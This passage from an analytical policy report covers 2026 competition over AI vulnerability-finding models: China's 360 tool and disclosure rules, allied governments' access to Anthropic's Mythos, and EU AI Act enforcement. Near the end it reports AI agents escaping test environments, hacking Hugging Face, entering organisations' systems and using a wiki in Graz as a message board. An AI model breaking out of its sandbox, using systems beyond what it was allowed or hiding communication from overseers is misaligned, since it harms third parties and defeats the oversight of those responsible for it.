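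That is about 3% of the total. The rest may be genuine flaws that nobody has checked yet, but may also include duplicates and trivial errors. Even the figure of 105 confirmations comes from Zhou. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* notes that nobody can verify his claims without independent tests.

Outsiders could check little of what Anthropic claimed in April either. SecurityWeek reported complaints that the public catalogue of flaws credited the company with only a few dozen. But AISI tested Mythos within days, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said the model helped it find more than 270 flaws in the browser. Tulong Feng has no comparable endorsement from a foreign software maker or testing body.

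Zhou put the best Chinese models 20% to 30% behind the best Western ones, though it is unclear what that percentage measures. His company tries to compensate by combining the models with conventional security tools and the knowledge of its own specialists. This approach is plausible because much of finding flaws consists of running programs and checking the results, and good tools can help a weaker model with both. The approach probably helps less with joining several flaws into a complete attack, which Mythos Preview did.

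Zhou justified the products by arguing that China needs a deterrent in cyberspace like the mutual deterrence that has kept nuclear powers from nuclear war. He warned that the United States could use Mythos to scan Chinese systems while China remained blind, and he took the export order on Fable 5 as proof that Washington wanted a monopoly. Quartz (2026) quotes him saying that such a powerful weapon "cannot be held only by others".

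One weakness in the analogy is that a state can display its warheads and still have them, but once it reveals a software flaw, the maker can patch it. Zhou also sells the products he was recommending. Still, his view of flaws as a national asset is not new. In 2017, 360's chief executive called them "important strategic resources" that should stay in China, according to Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

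Like Anthropic, 360 restricted access to its flaw-finding tool. In a Chinese-language note for the research firm Gartner, Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026) write that only 360's partners in an elite domestic alliance can use it. They warn heads of IT in China of a "double exclusion", in which a company outside the alliance can get neither Mythos nor the Chinese substitute. A European manufacturer with a factory in China could easily be in this position.

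### The two-day rule

Rules that three Chinese authorities issued in July 2021 partly determine what happens to a flaw that Tulong Feng finds. The rules took effect that September, and the law firm Fangda Partners still lists them as current law in its China chapter of *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

Summaries in English often say that anyone who finds a flaw in China must report it to the state. The text is narrower. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, set out the duties of each group, and they list the two-day deadline only for companies that provide software or hardware. Suppose an outside researcher tells a Chinese router maker on a Monday that its router has a flaw:

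1. The maker must immediately check the report, assess the possible damage and arrange a repair.
2. By Wednesday it must file the flaw on a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), whether or not a patch exists.
3. If the flaw is in a component from another company, the maker must tell that company. It must also warn affected customers and explain how to fix the problem.
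4. MIIT shares the report with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and with CNCERT/CC, the national centre that coordinates responses to cyber incidents.

A maker that refuses to correct a breach, or whose breach has serious consequences, faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan (up to about $75,000). The person directly in charge can also be fined.

The rules only encourage researchers to tell the government about a flaw, but they restrict what researchers may publish and share. Researchers normally may not publish a flaw until the maker has dealt with it. To publish earlier, they must assess the case jointly with the maker and report to both ministries. They also may not exaggerate the danger or publish tools made for attacks. The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* also lists a ban on giving unpublished details to anyone overseas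 except the product's maker. So if Tulong Feng finds a flaw in Windows, 360 may tell Microsoft but not AISI or an American security company.

The government seems to expect more than the text requires. In December 2021 it suspended Alibaba Cloud from a partnership for failing to report a serious flaw in Log4j, widely used open-source software that Alibaba had not made. Cary and Del Rosso infer from this case that companies must also report flaws they find in other people's code. If a company tells only the software's maker, the effect is similar, because a maker that does business in China must then report the flaw within two days.

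### Do the reports reach state hackers?

The Chinese authorities present the rules as a way to protect computer users. DigiChina's *Chinese Rules for Managing Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Published in Draft Form* (2019) translates an early version, whose first article lists prompt patching and better protection as aims. According to The Hacker News (2021), the final rules are meant to standardise how people discover, report, repair and publish flaws, and they forbid using a flaw to endanger network security. Several provisions match good practice elsewhere. For example, Western researchers also usually give a maker time to prepare a patch before they publish a flaw.

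Critics object mainly to the two-day deadline, because the government usually learns of a flaw while every affected machine is still open to attack. Cary and Del Rosso traced what happens to the reports after that. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partner organisations can see reports submitted to MIIT. These partners include:

- the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau that, according to experts they cite, has spent twenty years getting early access to flaws;
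- Beijing Topsec, a military contractor connected to the hacking of the American health insurer Anthem;
- a centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that researches both attack and defence.

The Ministry of State Security also has its own database of flaws, which does not depend on the 2021 rules. In 2023 the ministry had 151 private partner companies, which must supply it with flaws every year to keep their status. Cary and Del Rosso calculated that the minimum requirements add up to 1,955 flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. They consider it almost certain that the ministry evaluates these flaws for use in attacks.

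Hacking contests may be another source. According to an analysis on Lawfare, employees of i-SOON, a Chinese espionage contractor, believed that security agencies passed exploits from the Tianfu Cup to contractors. 360 won the contest in 2026.

There is less evidence of what the state does with the flaws. The security company Recorded Future found in 2017 that the Ministry of State Security's database had probably delayed publishing serious flaws while hackers used them, but that was four years before the new rules. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called the 2021 rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. Their argument about the newer system is based on who can read the reports, and that access makes misuse easy but does not prove that it has happened.

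They also found that CNCERT/CC's database for industrial control systems, which run factories and power plants, published a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. This drop is hard to explain if MIIT collects reports mainly to get flaws fixed. If it had passed them on to the makers, patches should have followed and the flaws should have appeared in the database. At least one foreign company that reported flaws in its own products to MIIT said it received no reports in return.

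But Cary and Del Rosso see a defensive benefit. They could not confirm whether Chinese security companies can read the reports, but companies with access could learn to detect attacks on a flaw before the maker has fixed it. MIIT also helps some developers repair their products.

Katie Moussouris, an American expert on flaw reporting, raised a different objection in The Record. She warned that collecting unpatched flaws in one place creates a target for thieves, and she worried that other governments would copy China. Her warning also applies to the American clearinghouse for flaws that Trump ordered in June 2026, although American companies can choose whether to work with it.

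AI makes these concerns more pressing. If a tool finds flaws faster than makers can fix them, the government will have more unpatched flaws on file, and for longer. Benincasa believes that China's system may matter more than how 360 and Anthropic compare technically, because closer ties between companies and the state can allow discoveries to become attacks more directly. On this view, a Chinese tool much weaker than Mythos could still be dangerous.

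### GLM-5.2 and the case for open weights

360 kept its tool for its partners, but Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model shortly before Zhou's presentation. Open weights suit Chinese users who cannot buy American services.

A security company in Beijing can build GLM-5.2 into its products without fear that Z.ai or a foreign government will switch it off. It can also run the model on its own machines, so its customers' code and any flaws in that code stay inside the company.

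Open weights also help Z.ai abroad. A foreign company that won't send confidential code to a server in China may be willing to run a Chinese model in its own data centre, and since the June suspension it has more reason to want a model that no government can withdraw. These customers also run the model on their own chips, which matters a great deal to a developer in a country short of them. The Next Web describes Beijing using cheap, downloadable models to present China as the country that makes AI available to everyone.

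But by releasing its weights, Z.ai gives up control over misuse and some income. When it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, it described its business as selling access to models as a service, and other companies can now use its weights to offer the same service.

This drawback will grow as the models improve. Z.ai's founder, the Tsinghua professor Tang Jie, estimated that a Chinese model of Mythos's class would arrive before the first quarter of 2027, The Decoder reports. He did not commit Z.ai to publishing the weights of such a model, and China's best-known answer to Mythos so far is a closed product. Beijing might not want Z.ai to publish the weights, since that would help foreign defenders find and repair the flaws that Zhou regards as strategic resources.

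### Chinese AI rules in 2025 and 2026

China regulates AI more heavily than the American government does, though mostly to address different dangers. Before launch, a public chatbot must go through an assessment that focuses on its output, including whether it produces politically forbidden content. Since January 2025, a regulation on network data has also required generative AI providers to manage the security of their training data. Since September 2025, they have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

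In the same month a national standards committee published a new version of its AI safety framework, which discusses the use of AI in cyberattacks and the loss of human control over advanced systems. The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it.

China's legislature then added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. It adopted the amendment on 28 October 2025, according to a translation published by NIAID, an American health research agency, and the new text took effect on 1 January 2026. The article provides for state support for AI research and computing infrastructure, and calls for ethical standards, risk monitoring and stronger security supervision. It sets out a policy for regulators to develop and does not specify which tests developers must run.

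China has also had a counterpart to AISI since early 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Unlike AISI, it is a network of existing universities and institutes. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment described its origins in June 2025.

Tulong Feng may not need an assessment before launch, because that requirement applies to services for the general public and 360 supplies the tool only to selected companies. The rules on flaws apply to what the tool finds, but they govern how each flaw is handled and do not limit how capable the tool may become.

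## Which allied governments got access, when and on what terms?

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models out of China. They dealt with US allies one at a time, and access varied widely. British government testers had Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Germany's national cybersecurity agency held talks that month but did not test a model. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, got a Mythos model in September. The US government gained a say in who got access in June, and in September it was asking the companies to delay access even for Britain.

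In this table, "reported" marks claims that rest on unnamed sources or on a single press report.

| Government or agency | Model | Promised | Received | Kind of access | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: AISI | Mythos Preview | No public promise | April 2026 | Testing | Anthropic |
| Germany: BSI | Mythos Preview | No known offer | Not by April 2026 | Talks only | Anthropic |
| Japan: three banks | Mythos Preview | May 2026 (reported) | May 2026 (reported) | Defensive | Anthropic, after US-Japanese talks (reported) |
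| EU: ENISA | OpenAI's latest models, later including GPT-6 Astra | May 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | Testing (reported) | OpenAI |
| EU: ENISA | Mythos Preview offered, Mythos 5 delivered | Late May 2026 | By 10 September 2026 | Testing | Anthropic, with delays after the US order of June |
| About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries | Mythos Preview | 2 June 2026 | After each met Anthropic's security requirements | Defensive | Anthropic, after consulting Washington |
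| NATO and India's CERT-In | Mythos Preview | June 2026 (reported) | Unconfirmed | Defensive | Anthropic, after consulting Washington |
| Britain: AISI | Mythos 5.1 | No public promise | Not before release on 1 September 2026 | None | Anthropic, at the White House's request (reported) |
| Britain: AISI | Model behind Mythos 5.2 | October 2026, when Washington dropped its request (reported) | Before 9 November 2026 | Testing | Anthropic |
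| Britain: AISI | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | No public promise | Results published 1 December 2026 | Testing, safeguards off | OpenAI |

### Britain's early tests

Britain set up AISI in 2023, and leading American developers have since voluntarily let it test models before release. The institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

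AISI could start quickly because it already had graded hacking exercises and a simulated corporate network, and had tested earlier models on them. A government without such tests would have needed months to build them, as AISI did for its later network, Zero Energy. The British institute also has more money than its American counterpart. An Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), puts the American budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million.

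Anthropic had something to gain as well, because AISI's results were the best independent evidence in April that the model really was unusually capable.

British companies had to get access separately. Some financial institutions in Britain had received the model shortly before 1 June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) reports that BT was the first British firm to join publicly, so others may already have joined without announcing it.

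### The European Union's five months of talks

According to Semafor, Anthropic's April group included no organisation based in the EU. The Decoder reported that month that Germany's BSI had talked to Anthropic but had not tested the model. Semafor also reports that in May, after Anthropic had turned down European regulators, OpenAI said it would give the EU access to its latest model.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, held four or five meetings with Anthropic that spring. Euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank wanted access too, because Mythos had found flaws in software that European banks use. In the last week of May, Commission officials flew to San Francisco to press for access. Anthropic told the Commission that weekend that ENISA could have the model.

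The Next Web quotes an ENISA spokesperson saying that "the conditions are still being agreed", although the same article announced that the standoff was over. Reaching agreement took more than three months. The two sides argued over the type and scope of ENISA's access, Business Standard reports, and the American export order of 12 June complicated the talks further.

On 10 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The model was already outdated, because Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier and ENISA did not get it. News outlets measure Europe's wait from different starting points. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five months of negotiations, from April, while Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts from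 June, when Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its first partners.

It is also unclear what ENISA may do with Mythos 5. In May, Anthropic offered membership of Project Glasswing, which exists for defensive work, but Regnier spoke only of testing. If the agreement allows only testing, ENISA can warn member states about the model's abilities but cannot use it to search their networks for flaws.

ENISA also has GPT-6 Astra. Regnier said ENISA received OpenAI's latest models, including Astra, before Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), and BDM reports that the agency is testing both. This access may not be much of a privilege, because Astra is on general sale with filters against advanced hacking work. Neither report specifies whether ENISA got a version without those filters, as AISI did.

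ENISA's access to Mythos has not yet changed its official rating of the cyber threat to the EU. The current rating, "substantial", covers the two years to July 2026, before ENISA had access. In November, ENISA was still working out how AI should affect the rating, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026).

### Japan's banks and the June expansion

Three Japanese banks reportedly received Mythos in May, after US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Japan's prime minister. Semafor relayed the report without naming the banks.

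On 2 June Anthropic opened Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, for a total of about 200. It chose organisations whose software many others depend on, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion added the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware industries. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got the model, so access did not automatically begin on 2 June.

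Anthropic declined to name the newcomers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The best available list of countries comes from one person who spoke to the Financial Times. According to Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations, Australia among new partners*, which relays it, the list consists of seven EU members (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), Britain, Switzerland, Australia, New Zealand, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India.

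The Financial Times also named some recipients, including Samsung, the payments network Swift, the securities depository Euroclear, NATO and ENISA, according to Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos*. ENISA did not get access until three months after the Financial Times report, so the claim about NATO should also be treated with caution. So should a Bloomberg report, relayed in Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India*, that India's computer emergency team, CERT-In, would get the model.

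Swift and Euroclear both have their headquarters in Belgium, so European companies may have been using Mythos while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was still negotiating. This may be partly because Anthropic was looking for organisations that maintain important software, and ENISA mainly advises governments and coordinates their work.

### What Washington controlled before June

Reports conflict on whether the White House already controlled foreign access before the export order of 12 June. Some suggest that access to Mythos was arranged through Washington. The Japanese banks reportedly got the model after Bessent's meeting, and Business Today mentions earlier talks between India and American officials about testing it. But when the Commission wanted access, its officials went to San Francisco, and The Next Web suggests that European pressure changed Anthropic's mind.

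Anthropic has confirmed only that it consulted the government. In April it said that it was discussing Mythos Preview's offensive and defensive abilities with American officials. In June it said that the Glasswing expansion followed several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. It did not say in either statement that officials chose or rejected any recipient. The government did not require a licence for the model until the June order. It may have had an informal veto, since a company that needs the government's goodwill might drop a recipient if an official asked, but these statements are not evidence of one.

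American influence is much better documented after June, and it outlasted the order. The Commerce Department lifted its controls at the end of June, but foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved, according to Business Standard. The announcement that Mythos 5 was available again, listed on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, mentions only American organisations.

One likely reason for the delay is that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on releasing current and future models in return for the lifting of the controls. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), published on 21 August, describes the company as still widening Glasswing "in collaboration with our partners in the U.S. Government". Anthropic apparently did not feel free to supply foreigners on its own, even though they no longer needed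 a licence.

### The request that American agencies test first

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to certain American organisations only, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). The UK's AISI did not get to test it beforehand, which *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests. AISI could still use Fable 5.1, which is on general sale and has the same underlying model, but Fable's safeguards block much of the hacking that AISI would want to measure.

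A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

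A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Similarly, the voluntary review in President Trump's order of 2 June gives the government access before other trusted partners.

The same official said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, it had not delayed Britain for long before September. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview within days of the model's announcement in April, though American agencies may have tested it earlier, since Anthropic was already talking to officials about it.

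It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the cause, while Stan writes only that Anthropic appears to have agreed to it. When it released the model, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access to domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts two refusals by Anthropic within a month, but the other reports name only Mythos 5.1. Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment.

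On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had changed its mind. LBC, citing that report, attributed the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately confirmed the report.

The release of Mythos 5.2 on 9 November provided firmer evidence. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI tested the underlying model before its release, so Britain regained early access within about ten weeks of losing it. American agencies may still get access first, because they could have tested the model before AISI did without delaying its release.

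### Access in December 2026

AISI now has models from both companies again. Its results of 1 December covered two versions of OpenAI's Astra, and it plans to test other developers' models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

The newest Anthropic model ENISA is known to have access to is still Mythos 5, two versions behind the latest. In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 flaws that were already public, Mythos 5.1 found 78.3% and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6%. A Mozilla engineer says Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results when searching Firefox for flaws. Both figures come from the launch publicity and may overstate the improvement. But if the improvement is close to that large, an agency that tests only Mythos 5 will underestimate what the newest version can do.

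ENISA may be able to apply for the newer model like any other organisation. In October Anthropic moved the Glasswing partners into its three-tier Cyber Verification Program and opened the program to applications for Mythos 5.1. It added Mythos 5.2 in November. On its product page, Anthropic requires applicants to pass vetting but mentions no restriction to American organisations. It does not say there how many foreign applicants have succeeded or whether the US government sees their names.

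The published price has fallen, but the terms still give Anthropic a lot of information. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing partners were to pay for Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A national cyber agency could therefore be leaving a month's record of its own weaknesses with a foreign company. Anthropic is preparing an alternative that stores the data on the customer's own infrastructure.

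A company can also benefit from Mythos without using it directly. Since 21 August, businesses with a Claude Enterprise plan have been able to use Claude Security, a product in which a Mythos model scans their own code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic mentions no limit by country, so a Dutch or Japanese manufacturer may be able to get Mythos's findings even if its government has no access. The product is of little use to a government tester, who needs to see what the model does when someone asks it to attack.

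### What explains the differences?

AISI's experience over the year is the clearest evidence that American permission mattered. The institute tested Mythos Preview in April, did not test Mythos 5.1 in September, and tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Its access changed because the American position changed, not because its staff became less competent. If the Telegraph is right, British diplomacy helped to change that position back.

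Permission explains much less about April, when no American order prevented Anthropic from giving the BSI access. Anthropic chose Britain's AISI, which had tests ready and years of experience with American models. Technical capacity probably mattered a great deal, though only Anthropic knows how much. In September the White House still put its own agencies ahead of AISI, although the US centre that tests AI models has far less money than AISI and, according to Broadband Breakfast, no permanent leader. The National Security Agency can also test models, and the stated aim was to protect American systems first, so the quality of British testing probably didn't affect the decision.

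ENISA's access depended heavily on the developer. OpenAI and Anthropic are both American and negotiated with the same European officials, but OpenAI offered access in May and had delivered it by September with no publicly reported dispute, while Anthropic first refused and then negotiated for months. Their release strategies explain much of the difference. OpenAI already sold its models widely, so it gave up little by sharing them, whereas Anthropic was offering a model that it would not sell to the public.

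Anthropic made the recipient's security a formal condition of joining Glasswing, but it is hard to tell how often this determined who got access. The Next Web guesses that the talks with ENISA stalled over where data would be stored, which systems ENISA could examine and how it could share findings with member states. A list of unpatched flaws passed to 27 governments could leak from any of them, so Anthropic would have had good reason to insist on limits. However, the parties have not disclosed what they disagreed about, and the export order could account for part of the delay.

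## What power does European Union law give over models built in America?

In the spring of 2026 the European Commission could only ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. Since 2 August it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model, order changes to it, take it off the EU market and fine its developer. These powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, which applies to American companies as well as European ones. They work better against models that a company sells in Europe than against those it keeps out. By early December the Commission had publicly used only the mildest power, requesting information.

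### Which models and developers the AI Act covers

The Act covers any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. A San Francisco company that sells access to its model in Lyon must therefore comply, and normally has to appoint a representative in the EU. Slaughter and May's *The EU AI Act* (2026) describes a second, vaguer rule for AI systems, which are products built around a model rather than models themselves. The Act covers a foreign system if people in the EU use its output. Read literally, this could include an American product just because someone shared text it generated with people in the EU, although the Commission has said that incidental or unforeseeable use should not be enough.

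Developers of all general-purpose models must document them, inform companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning their abilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in the American control on model weights, which BIS never enforced. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations as having systemic risk.

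Slaughter and May considers the threshold both too wide and too narrow. The threshold will cover more and more models as computing power grows. But it can miss a model distilled from a stronger one, because the Commission's guidelines do not count the computing power used to train the stronger model. None of these duties would apply to a specialised hacking model that was not general-purpose. CMS sees little doubt that Mythos would count as a model with systemic risk.

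Developers of such models have four further duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026):

- evaluate the model, including with tests that try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks it poses;
- document serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack.

A developer cannot avoid these duties by publishing the model's weights. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Models already on the market by that date have longer to comply.

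The delay to the AI Act reported in the news did not affect the rules for general-purpose models or the Commission's powers to enforce them. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

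### The Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties in broad terms, so independent experts wrote a more detailed Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of general-purpose models, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

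Under the security chapter, as CMS reads it, a developer must complete a full assessment of the risks, and the measures to reduce them, two weeks before placing a model on the EU market. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable and expects it to stay that way. *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* (Farrell, 2026) points out that the EU requires no official approval before even the riskiest general-purpose models are released, although it requires advance checks for some high-risk AI systems.

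The EU's guidance on reducing risk also recommends staged access, vetted users and limits on releasing weights. GGI, a network of law and accounting firms, observes that Anthropic appears to be doing this with Mythos. A European official who complains about restricted release is therefore objecting to a measure that the EU's guidance recommends.

Companies that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission promises signatories "increased trust", but Slaughter and May notes that nobody yet knows what this will mean in practice.

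### The Commission's powers, from mildest to most severe

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on AI models across the EU. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the articles that give the Office its powers.

| Power | Article | What the Commission can do | Known use by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information | 91 | Ask for documents and explanations | August, October and November |
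| Evaluation | 92 | Test the model or have experts test it | None announced |
| Required measures | 93 | Order the developer to comply or reduce risks | None announced |
| Market restriction | 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU | Mentioned publicly in September |
| Fine | 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

When the Commission requests information, it must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, the information it wants and the deadline. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that companies need not answer a "simple" request about an AI system, but risk a fine if they give a misleading answer. The rules are stricter for general-purpose models. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* reports that the Commission can fine a developer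 just for refusing a request.

According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the Commission's AI Office must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, before it evaluates a model. It can evaluate a model either to check compliance, if the information it has obtained is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks in the EU, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel.

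Once an evaluation begins, the Commission can demand much deeper access than any customer has. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it as things the Commission can ask to access. If the evaluation calls for it, the Commission can demand every level of access that the developer's employees have, and can go beyond that. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hamper the tests, so the Commission could presumably insist on a version without safeguards, as AISI had for Astra. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, whereas Anthropic normally keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days.

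If the Commission finds a problem, it would usually hold a structured dialogue with the developer before ordering measures. During these talks the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Washington reached a similar result with Anthropic in June, but only after it had cut off access to the models. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, temporarily keeping a model off the market on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act and that serious damage to health, safety or another public interest is likely.

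Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine would be €1.5 billion for a company with €50 billion in annual turnover, and €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million.

Using these powers takes skilled staff. McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission set up a 38-person enforcement team at the end of July. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Farrell notes that AISI pays its technical experts double the normal civil service salary, while the AI Office hires its specialists on contracts that it must renew every year, for at most six years.

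### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission first used its powers in late August, when it requested information from providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The lawyer Mätzler dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date seems more likely, because Mätzler represents developers in these dealings and 29 August was a Saturday.

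Some of the requests were about safety, specifically how developers protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, that had not published summaries of their training data and had not been talking informally to the AI Office. The Commission did not name any recipients, but its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

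The Commission then turned to AI agents that had escaped from tests. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic later found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board.

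OpenAI filed an incident report on the Graz case, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when it arrived. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew about this one weeks before the company confirmed it. On 11 September Regnier told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

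The Commission stopped short of that. After consulting its scientific panel on 9 October, it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for detailed information. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission considered what the companies had volunteered insufficient. On 6 November it sent further questions about the number of incidents, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. Three days later in Lisbon, Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

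OpenAI and Anthropic had both replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies.

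### Does the Act apply to a model that escapes from a test?

These proceedings would face a legal obstacle because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Digital Omnibus left that exemption in place. Legal experts therefore doubt that the Act covers laboratory accidents.

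Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a different reading from a Commission official. According to the official, the Commission does not apply the rules during testing, but the Act applies if the model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face.

This is hard to reconcile with the wording, because the exemption ends when a developer places a model on the market, and a model that breaks out of a test has not been offered to anyone. The Commission has two better arguments. First, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and a test that reaches live systems on the internet arguably counts as such testing, even if nobody intended it to. Second, if a model was already on sale in Europe when it escaped, the exemption for research before release should not protect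 its developer. The duty to assess risks also covers risks that arise during development, so Bloomberg's sources suggest that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment.

OpenAI's report on the Graz incident may suggest that the company thought the Act applied, or that it preferred not to find out.

### Can the Commission demand a model withheld from Europe?

A company can also choose to keep a finished model out of Europe, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it gave Mythos Preview to selected American organisations. Reuters' *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says* (2026) reports that the Commission then relied on the Code of Practice. Regnier said signatories had to assess and reduce the risks of a service that "may or may not" be offered in Europe. But the Code is voluntary, and agreeing to assess risks does not commit a company to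 letting the Commission test its model.

Lawyers and policy analysts read the Act differently. CMS considers it unclear whether the Act applies when someone uses a model blocked in the EU to attack European software. It thinks Anthropic could probably rely on the research exemption. That seems generous, because Anthropic's partners were using the model to repair real products and would pay for it once their credits ran out. Farrell argues that the Act applies from the earliest stage of training if the developer plans to sell the model in the EU. One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, supports this by referring to risks "along the entire lifecycle of the model". But this argument is weak for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make that model generally available.

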